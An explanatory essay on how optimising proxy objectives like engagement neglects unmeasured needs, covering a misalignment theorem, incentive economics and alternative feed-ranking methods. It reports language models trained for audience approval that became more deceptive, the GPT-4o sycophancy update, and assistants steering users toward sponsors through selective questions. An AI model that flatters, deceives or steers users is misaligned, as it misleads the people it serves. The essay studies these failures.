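Lawsuits, taxes and settlements are meant to make companies count harms that their objectives leave out. Any system that searches for the highest score tends to neglect what the score doesn't count, whether it is a company maximising profit or a formula maximising predicted clicks. The damage depends on how badly people need the missing thing, so the same omission can be a modest loss in one country and a disaster in another.

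### Ten units of effort

Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between entertainment (*e*) and safety (*s*). In a calm country, its service is worth √*e* + √*s* to the people who live there. The square roots mean that each added unit of either does less good than the one before, as a tenth team of moderators does less than the first. The best split is five units each, which is worth √5 + √5 = 4.47. A company that counts only entertainment puts all ten units there, which is worth √10 = 3.16, or 29 percent less than the best split.

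In a country in crisis, safety matters three times as much, so the service is worth √*e* + 3√*s*. The best split is now one unit of entertainment and nine of safety, worth 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. A company that counts only entertainment still puts all ten units into it and produces 3.16, which is now 68 percent less than the best split.

A company that gives safety the wrong weight still does much better than one that leaves it out. If it uses the calm country's even split in the crisis, it produces √5 + 3√5 = 8.94, a loss of only 11 percent. If it gives safety a weight of one-third, a ninth of the correct weight, it spends nine units on entertainment and one on safety and produces 6, which is poor but nearly twice what it gets by leaving safety out. A company entering a country it doesn't understand can therefore avoid the worst outcome by giving safety some weight, even if it doesn't know exactly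 how dangerous the country is.

This result depends on the square roots. If the service were worth *e* + 3*s*, the tenth unit of safety would do as much good as the first. A company that gave safety a weight of 0.9 would then spend everything on entertainment, as it would if it ignored safety. A small weight protects a need only if the first efforts to meet it do a lot of good. That is probably true of moderation, since a company with no Burmese readers can learn a great deal from the first few it hires.

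The next table shows what happens as the company moves effort from safety to entertainment.

| Units of entertainment | Value the company counts | Value in the calm country | Value in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 9.90 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In the calm country, raising entertainment from two units to five makes people better off. If the company checked at that point, it would find that its objective was working and might reasonably continue. Beyond five units, people lose more from reduced safety than they gain from added entertainment. In the crisis, even the step from two to five does harm, so a successful trial in the calm country would be a bad guide to the effect in the crisis.

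### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general version of this. They imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot, and who gives it a proxy objective. They assume that:

- The person values several things, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, so the world can't have more and more of everything.
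- The proxy counts some of these things but not all.
- The robot keeps raising the proxy until it reaches the highest possible score, or raises it without limit if there is no highest score.

If the robot settles on a final outcome, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If some safety were left, the robot could still raise its score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for more entertainment, so it would not have settled yet.

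Their main theorem shows that the robot will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad for the person, which is typical when extra amounts of a thing are worth less and less. The second is that something the proxy omits can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a feed that has four valuable features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of those amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. A system that counts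 only revenue and engagement quality can raise the total to 20 at first, but it keeps giving up diversity and well-being until it has about 7.1 each of the two features it counts and none of the others. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem assumes that the omitted need competes with the things the proxy counts. When Facebook stopped giving weight to the "angry" reaction, engagement didn't fall, so at that point the company could make the feed less angry without losing engagement. When two goals don't compete, optimising for one doesn't require sacrificing the other, but it doesn't protect the other either.

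The omitted thing must also be able to fall a long way. In the worked example, the company can't spend less than nothing on safety, so the loss stops at 29 or 68 percent. But safety can sometimes fall below the level that zero effort would leave, because a network can also use up trust that neighbours had in each other before it arrived. The harm may then be much greater than what the company saved on moderators.

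A system that stops early may do no harm, as in the calm country at five units. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises for this reason. It is hard to know where to stop, because the proxy keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that can't change anything its proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. They admit that such a robot is hard to build, because the designer would have to protect many things without being able to list them.

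The designer's other option is to keep changing the proxy. In the calm country, with two units of entertainment and eight of safety, more entertainment adds 0.35 in value per unit and more safety adds 0.18, so the proxy can count only entertainment for now. The rates become equal at five units each, and the designer should stop using that proxy then. In the crisis, from the same starting point, more safety adds 0.53 per unit, so the designer should count safety first.

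Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who keeps making such changes can guarantee improvement, but only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for the designer to react. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a lot of safety for a tiny gain in entertainment, and the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The designer must also be able to see what is happening. Facebook could change its ranking weights at any time, but for years it had only a handful of people who could read posts from Myanmar.

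A more intelligent system would correct the omission only as far as this served its existing objective. A far-sighted system that maximised engagement would protect its users so that they stayed alive and kept using the service, but only as far as this raised engagement. It would have even less reason to protect people who never used the service. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that engagement objectives cover too short a time and too few people, and that a better optimiser with the same objective has the same faults. The theorem supports this, since it holds whatever method the robot uses.

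### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in human workers decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the tested skills.

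In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between tasks, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be, and sometimes it should be zero. A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but it is harder to write a contract that rewards attention to detail. If the work is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract in the model pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed.

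Suppose a service is worth √(*e* × *s*), where *e* and *s* are the hours its staff spend on entertainment and safety, so it has no value without some safety. The staff will work ten hours for a fixed salary and divide their time as the manager asks. With five hours on each task, the service is worth 5. If the manager adds a bonus for entertainment, the staff may work twelve hours instead of ten, but they will spend all twelve on entertainment, and the service will be worth nothing.

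The result changes if work on one task also helps with the other. If drilling basic skills also makes it easier to teach harder ones, a bonus for test scores does less damage and may be a good idea. Removing spam from a social network may have this effect, because it makes the feed both safer and more pleasant.

A fixed wage works only because most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, whereas a ranking formula can't order posts without an objective. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestions apply more easily to ranking. An employer can forbid activities that compete with an important but unmeasured task, as firms do when they restrict outside work. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, with strong incentives only for the first. If Gathimba is right that Facebook held back from removing hateful posts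 to protect its engagement measure, then Facebook didn't keep the two kinds of work separate, and judged its safety work partly by a measure designed for the feed.

Strong incentives are less dangerous when the person responding to them also bears the consequences that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants usually get no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee loses money later if the restaurant's reputation suffers, but a manager may have left by then. Liability for harm is meant to make social media companies bear such consequences too.

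### Serving the operator or serving society

The worked example gives safety a weight of 3 in the crisis but doesn't specify whose weight that is. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains in detail the distinction Brookings applied to Twitter between direct alignment, which serves the goals of an AI system's operator, and social alignment, which serves those of society.

In a story with two versions, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. In the first version, he is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation. In the second, he finds out and carries on. The software and its effects may be identical in both. In the first version, direct alignment, meaning that the system does what its operator wants, has failed because Mark left something he cared about out of the objective. A better objective would help.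 In the second, the system does what Mark wants and the harm falls on other people. Better engineering won't fix that because Mark has no wish to use it, so the remedy has to come from social pressure, law or taxes.

Facebook's failure in Myanmar looks like partly an oversight and partly disregard of a known danger. Nothing suggests the company wanted the violence, and it improved its moderation once the failure became notorious. But local groups had been warning its staff about the danger for years, so by 2017 it could hardly claim it had simply overlooked safety.

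Social alignment has its own difficulty because society rarely has one set of goals. Majority votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings avoids all such problems except letting one person decide. Korinek and Balwit argue that a system can still follow the preferences on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives. The crisis is therefore easier to judge than the calm country, because almost everyone would agree that preventing a massacre matters more than a livelier feed, while people will keep disagreeing about how much swearing a feed should contain.

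The answer also depends on who belongs to the society. Korinek and Balwit observe that a system can serve a company, a country or humanity as a whole, and that their interests can conflict. In Myanmar the conflict was severe, because much of the majority was hostile to the Rohingya. A system that followed national opinion in 2017 might have made things worse. This is a strong reason to build in basic rights, because they protect a minority even when the people around it would vote to harm it. Korinek and Balwit describe such rights as one way for a society to record what it agrees on.

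### Language models that compete for an audience

The theorem describes where a system ends up if it optimises completely, but no real system does that. To find out what a small amount of optimisation does, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained large language models, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to win over an audience. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them three tasks:

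- In the sales task, the model wrote pitches for electronic products from their descriptions on Amazon.
- In the election task, it wrote campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the United States Congress.
- In the social media task, it wrote posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 audience members with different life stories, each of whom chose one message and gave reasons. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the messages the audience preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training rewarded them only for writing the message the audience preferred.

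Another AI model then checked 1,024 new messages per task for harmful content. The table gives the results of training with text feedback. "False claims" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
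| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more popular and less truthful. Some of the made-up details were small. One trained model described a watch case to customers as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama.

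El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic. They report that a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, which means it rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. The sales results rest on much smaller numbers, with Qwen making about four more deceptive pitches in every thousand. El and Zou also report a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deception by 5.7 percent. The "sales" are contests that simulated customers decided, so nobody bought anything.

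The results depended heavily on the choice of audience. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories, populism still rose by an average of 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. In the main experiment, Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. An objective that leaves out truthfulness puts it at risk, but how much a model loses depends on what the audience rewards.

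El and Zou also tested whether real people agreed with the simulated customers. People chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, almost exactly as often as the simulation predicted. That is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but weaker evidence of how the models would behave after learning from real customers, who can discover that the case isn't silicone and send it back. El and Zou accept that real users might punish lies that a simulated audience can't detect.

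The experiment also revealed a gap in the safeguards of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train one of the company's models on the election task, but they found no similar barrier to training for sales or social media engagement.

### The flattering update

An omission of this kind affected the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

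OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks an update made its model flatter users more. OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to write more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

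Here the objective still included quality but gave approval too much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.78. If approval's weight rises to 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3, even though quality counts for as much as before. When a system must choose one answer or the other, a wrong weight can do as much damage as an omission, unlike in the example where effort could be split.

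None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up has much the same weakness as a click, because it records what someone thinks of an answer at the time. A user might like an answer that encourages them to quit their job, even if quitting later turns out badly for them.

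OpenAI corrected its mistake within days, while Facebook took years to assign enough people to Myanmar. This was partly because OpenAI's problem was much easier to see. The flattery affected the company's own users, many of whom wrote in a language its staff could read. OpenAI could also go back to the previous version of the model. It would have none of these advantages with a harm that fell mainly on non-users in a country where it had no staff.

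### Advertising in AI assistants

ChatGPT now depends partly on advertising for income, as social networks do. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial in the United States, starting on 9 February, for adults on the free version and the cheaper Go subscription. By the end of August, advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the ads had reached 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

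More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $1 billion a year in advertising revenue is less than a dollar per user, far less than Meta earns from each of its users. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a much weaker reason to hold people's attention than it gives Meta, at least for now. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and business customers.

OpenAI has made promises that address the obvious dangers. It says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* reports that OpenAI also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, won't show advertisements to children, and will keep them away from topics such as health and politics. People on the free version can turn advertisements off, but OpenAI then gives them fewer messages a day.

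If OpenAI keeps the promise about time spent, ChatGPT will differ from a social network in the most important respect. But outsiders can't easily check the promise, and OpenAI is getting better at measuring what advertisers want. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a special language model that works out what a user wants from several messages and runs an auction for the advertising space. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new tools for measuring whether advertisements work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a company that can measure advertising results precisely, but can hardly tell whether an answer was good for the user a month later, will find it easier to reward its staff for the advertising results.

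A promise about answers may also be too narrow, because an assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explains. Suppose someone mainly wants a quiet laptop, and the sponsored model is noisy but has the best battery. If the assistant asks only about battery life, the user answers truthfully and the assistant recommends the sponsored laptop. The part of the system that makes the recommendation needs no information about the sponsor, so a company could steer questions this way and still say that its final recommendations ignored sponsorship. The study used artificial shoppers, so it can't show how often real people would end up with the wrong product, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI does this.

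Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. A user request of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve. But this helps only people who suspect a bias and know what to ask for. The study singles out harmful sponsored products as an exception that calls for a policy response. A fairer comparison between products does little for someone who needs to be steered away from a harmful product altogether.

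### How a market differs from a single optimiser

The theorem is about one system with one objective, but a market has millions of buyers and sellers with different aims, so one company may sell what another leaves out. If parents will pay for a safer social network, for example, somebody can start one. Such competition protects many needs that a single optimiser would sacrifice, so the theorem does not prove that markets end in disaster.

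Prices also make some of the adjustments that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assign to the designer. When the price of tin rises in Hayek's example, the effect is as if someone had raised the weight of tin in the objective at the right moment. A ranking formula's weights, by contrast, stay the same until someone at the company changes them.

New companies and prices don't help when there is nobody to charge. Markets fail poor people and non-users in different ways. A poor person's safety counts in a market, but with too little weight. In the worked example's crisis, giving safety a weight of one-third instead of 3 reduced the value from 10 to 6. The safety of someone who has never joined the network may not count at all, and leaving safety out reduced the value to 3.16.

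Law and conscience also restrain companies. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company that respects society's rules will tend to pass them on to the AI systems it controls. A company's employees can also notice things that no measure records, as staff did at Facebook and testers did at OpenAI, but in both cases managers gave more weight to the numbers.

Competition can make an omission worse as well as better. A company without competitors could stop at five units of entertainment because its managers thought that was enough. If a rival offers eight and takes its users, the managers may have to match it.

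A single optimiser is also easier to correct than a market. OpenAI could withdraw a bad update within days because it controlled the model. Nobody controls a market's objective, and changing what companies must pay for can take years of lawsuits and legislation. But a mistake in a single system reaches all its users at about the same time. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if its objective leaves out something people need only in a crisis, the omission will affect every user who is in one.

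## What can designers put in place of engagement or sales?

A designer who distrusts engagement has to replace or supplement it. The smallest change is to train the same software to predict what people will say about a post as well as what they will do. Other changes limit harm, favour posts that opposing groups both like, or give safety more weight when a country becomes dangerous.

### Asking people what was worth their time

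A platform can show a one-question survey to a small random share of users just after they see a post. Each post gets very few answers, so a model learns from them to predict what other users would have said. The platform then adds this prediction to the post's ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already did this.

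Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when the company's older rules identified a video as a match, they were right only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on survey answers was right 63.2 percent of the time. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings became 5.4 percent more common and low ratings 6.8 percent less common. Engagement also rose by 5.2 percent.

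Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6 percent for one survey inside an online service. Suppose a platform asks 10,000 heavy users and 10,000 light users whether a video was worthwhile. Two percent of the heavy users answer, and 80 percent of those say yes. Only 0.5 percent of the light users answer, and 40 percent of those say yes. Of the 250 answers, 72 percent are positive. If those who answered are typical of their groups, the true figure is 60 percent. Counting each light user's answer four times gives the right result, because heavy users were four times as likely to answer. *USM* (2024) describes a more refined method that uses a model to estimate each person's chance of answering. But no weighting can help if the light users who disliked the video most were too annoyed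 to answer.

The wording of the question also matters. Cunningham and colleagues note that when people are asked whether posts are "worth your time", they give almost everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, because that is an easy standard to meet. They also found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers.

A company that replaces engagement with survey answers can still end up pursuing engagement if it asks people whether they will return. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, tested whether survey answers helped to predict who would come back the next day. The model was right 78 percent of the time without any survey, and adding answers about whether a video was worth people's time made no difference. Answers about how likely people were to return for similar posts raised the figure to 83 percent, and the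 team used this question in ranking. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03 percent and reports of bad content fell by about 1.4 percent. Users probably gained a little, but someone with weak self-control may truthfully predict that they will return to a feed they would rather quit.

Even a thoughtful survey answer measures only a post's value to the person answering. A man may sincerely say that a post accusing his neighbour of murder was worth his time, even if it harms the neighbour. Surveys can still help other people indirectly. Milli and colleagues found less anger and hostility in feeds re-sorted by what users said they wanted. According to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook ran a 15-day test in 2020 that added predictions of users' "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts, and this cut views of misinformation by 12 percent.

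### Penalties and limits

To count harm to other people, a designer can put it into the formula directly. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, set out a general way to do this, with weights for harms and benefits to outsiders and constraints on which solutions are allowed. For a feed, the two main versions are:

- **Penalty:** choose the feed with the highest value of engagement − *w* × predicted harm.
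- **Limit:** choose the feed with the highest engagement among those whose predicted harm is no more than *H*.

Suppose that *x* heated posts in every 100 add 12*x* − *x*² units of engagement, and that each does one unit of harm. With a penalty of 4 per unit of harm, the best feed has four heated posts. A limit of four units of harm gives the same feed. The penalty and the limit give different feeds once conditions change. In a tense week, people might respond more to heated posts, which would then add 20*x* − *x*² units of engagement, and each post might also do three times as much harm.

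| Conditions | Harm with the penalty | Harm with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 4 | 4 |
| People respond more | 8 | 4 |
| Posts do more harm | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 12 | 4 |

With a penalty, enough engagement can outweigh any amount of harm, so harm triples in the week when people respond more and posts also become more harmful. The limit prevents this, but when people respond more and the posts are no more harmful than usual, the company gets a third less engagement than it would with the penalty. Once harm is below the limit, the software also isn't rewarded for reducing it further, so the penalty does better when posts become more dangerous but no more popular. A cautious designer could use both a penalty and a limit.

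Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence from platforms about penalizing low-quality content in rankings. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and after three weeks watch time had fallen 0.5 percent. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

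A company that judges such changes after two weeks may therefore reject some that would benefit it within a year. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* finds that most platforms don't run comparisons for longer than a business quarter. But these cases concern low-quality posts that annoyed the platforms' own users. There is less reason to expect a company to recover its losses when the people it protects are not its users.

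Both versions also depend on software that can predict harm. If a company has no software that can detect hate speech in a language, it will predict no harm from posts in that language, and every feed will stay within the limit.

### Approval from opposed groups

Bridging is a way of ranking that favours posts which people who usually disagree both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them. A simple vote would let the larger side win, so the software tries to separate how helpful a note is from how well it suits one side. In simplified form, it assumes that:

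Rating = helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × slant of the note)

It estimates each rater's viewpoint and each note's helpfulness and slant from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to label users as left or right. Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1. Left-wing raters give note A 1.0 and right-wing raters give it 0.2, which fits a helpfulness of 0.6 and a slant of −0.4. Both sides give note B 0.7, so its helpfulness is 0.7 and its slant is zero. If 90 percent of raters are on the left, note A has the higher average rating, 0.92 to 0.70, but note B has the higher helpfulness, 0.7 to 0.6.

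Twitter's own researchers found in 2022 that people rated notes chosen this way as more helpful, and that these notes did more to correct false beliefs. But people on both sides have to find a note helpful before most users see it, so a fast rumour can spread before the note appears.

Bridging can also fail a minority that both sides dislike. In Myanmar, the main division among raters might be between supporters and opponents of the army. If both sides were hostile to the Rohingya, a false claim about that minority could win approval from both and count as bridging. The method protects a group only if enough raters belong to it or sympathise with it.

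Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking methods, three of which they chose through a competition. Four were designed to reduce hostility between the parties, and the fifth to improve people's knowledge of the news. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 United States election. The final sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds the extension did not change.

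Together, the five methods reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale of 100 degrees, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. The gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

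The method closest to true bridging used a language model to judge whether average Republicans and Democrats would both value a political post. Its effect on hostility was not statistically significant on its own. Two other methods had significant effects. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and moral outrage down. The other added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views, but people in that group reported worse experiences on the platforms.

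The results are modest. Stray and colleagues found effects on three of the ten main outcomes they examined, but none on support for political violence, the outcome that matters most in a country in crisis. The results also call for caution because only 3,739 people answered the final survey and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and publishers would adapt what they write. The complaints about Facebook's 2018 change make this plausible, but nobody has tested it.

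### Showing less hostile political content

A platform can also move only the most hostile political posts in the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help. A browser extension sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

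The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with changed feeds for the last seven. For one group, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 percent fewer of them. They ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than people with unchanged feeds. In a parallel experiment, participants saw more hostile posts and became 2.48 degrees cooler. Both estimates are imprecise. The true gain in warmth, for example, could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as expected, which makes chance a less likely explanation. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey at the end.

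The drop in engagement seems to have been small. An early version of the paper, released by Piccardi and colleagues in 2024, reported no significant change. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that in the published version, people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

A much larger experiment in 2020 by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no effect on attitudes. But most posts from like-minded friends aren't about politics, so the experiment mostly removed harmless material. Piccardi and colleagues changed less of the feed but chose posts by their content. It is still unclear whether the effect they found would last, because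 their changed feeds ran for only a week.

The method would need a lot of work before anyone could use it outside the United States. The eight attitudes come from research on American politics, and software built to find hostility between parties could miss hatred of an ethnic minority that all the main parties share. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts down instead of deleting them partly because of concerns about censorship. Moving a post down is less restrictive than deleting it, but the post still loses most of its audience if few people scroll far enough to see it.

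### Facebook's emergency measures

All of these methods can run the same way everywhere and at all times. Myanmar and Ethiopia show the need for an objective that changes when the danger does, and Facebook has tried something like this. Before the United States election of November 2020, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the company had "break-glass options" in case of unrest, according to Terra Daily's *Facebook warns of restrictions in case of US post-election turmoil*.

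Facebook made 63 such changes to its feed in 2020. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) discusses 12 that became public through a leaked memo. Jackson helped write the memo for the congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The table shows some of the changes.

| What Facebook did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Reduced the reach of likely hate speech and incitement | Ended in early December, restored after 6 January |
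| Reduced the reach of posts with keywords about voter fraud | Ended on 30 November, restored after 6 January, ended again in late January |
| Reduced the reach of publishers with low scores for news quality | Mostly ended after the election, restored briefly after 6 January |
| Stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old | Apparently still in force in 2024 |

Facebook used proportional demotion for hate speech and incitement. If its software estimated a 40 percent chance that a post broke the rules, the post lost 40 percent of its reach. This let the company limit the spread of posts it was not sure enough to delete. Executives were reluctant at first to act on such weak evidence, but the software was not accurate enough to catch most harmful posts any other way.

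Facebook dropped some of its other restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced growth too much for the harm they prevented. The reasons for ending the rest are less clear. Facebook seems to have ended them because the election was over, when it should have considered how much danger remained. The result was still in dispute, and groups claiming that the election had been stolen were growing in December.

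Nobody outside the company knows how much the measures achieved. They may also have distorted other research. In 2024 five social scientists pointed out that Guess and colleagues' study of chronological feeds had not accounted for the measures. If Facebook had temporarily made its ranked feed safer, comparing a chronological feed with it would understate the faults of the normal ranked feed. Guess and colleagues stand by their results.

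Facebook used emergency measures in poorer countries too. It reduced the reach of likely hate speech in Myanmar around the November 2020 election and again after the 2021 coup. In November 2021, the month Meareg Amare was murdered, Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) announced a tool that let Ethiopians hide their posts and photos from strangers. The tool doesn't stop a stranger from posting the user's address. Meta's *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) says that the company reviewed content in over 70 languages worldwide, which is fewer than the number spoken in Ethiopia alone.

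### What to decide before an emergency

A company that waits for violence before it writes its emergency rules will write them in a hurry, with its revenue at stake. It needs to settle at least four things in advance.

Engagement is a poor signal of a crisis, because activity also jumps during a football final. Better signals include recorded attacks, matching rumours aimed at two communities, and urgent warnings from several local groups that don't depend on each other. The number of user reports is easy to manipulate, and supporters of Myanmar's army are thought to have done so.

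The designer also has to choose how strong the signals of a crisis must be before emergency settings turn on. Suppose these settings cost $1 million a week in lost use and wrongly hidden posts, and prevent $10 million of harm if a crisis is coming. They are worth using whenever the chance of a crisis is above 10 percent. Nine in ten alarms raised at that threshold will be false. Managers who don't expect this will conclude that the system is broken and raise the threshold.

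A small panel of local organisations and outside experts could declare a crisis, instead of the company or the government. The company loses money by declaring one, so it has a reason to wait, and the government may be behind the violence. The company would have to agree beforehand to act on the panel's decision within hours. The panel's members might need to live abroad or stay anonymous.

In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for their predicted comments and shares, according to Cunningham and colleagues. It could keep a similar setting ready for any country, along with a lower threshold for reducing the reach of possible incitement. But changing the ranking doesn't affect private messages, which carried the matching rumours in Myanmar. Countering rumours there requires limits on forwarding and people who can publish a correction quickly.

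A fixed end date for the temporary settings may come too early, as it did in December 2020. With no end date, a temporary restriction on speech can become permanent. One solution is for the settings to expire after a few weeks unless the panel renews them and publishes its reasons.

### Who has the right to choose?

Many people would object that no designer has the standing to decide what others need. An engineer in California who ranks angry posts lower in Myanmar is deciding whose anger is legitimate, and that ranking could also demote angry posts by people organising against the army, as people did in 2021.

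Bullock and Korinek argue in *The problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, not free speech* that the objectives of these systems should reflect the broader values of society. Engagement isn't a neutral alternative, since somebody at the company chose to count a reply as 27 likes. Somebody has to choose the objectives, but a company's engineers have no special claim to make that choice.

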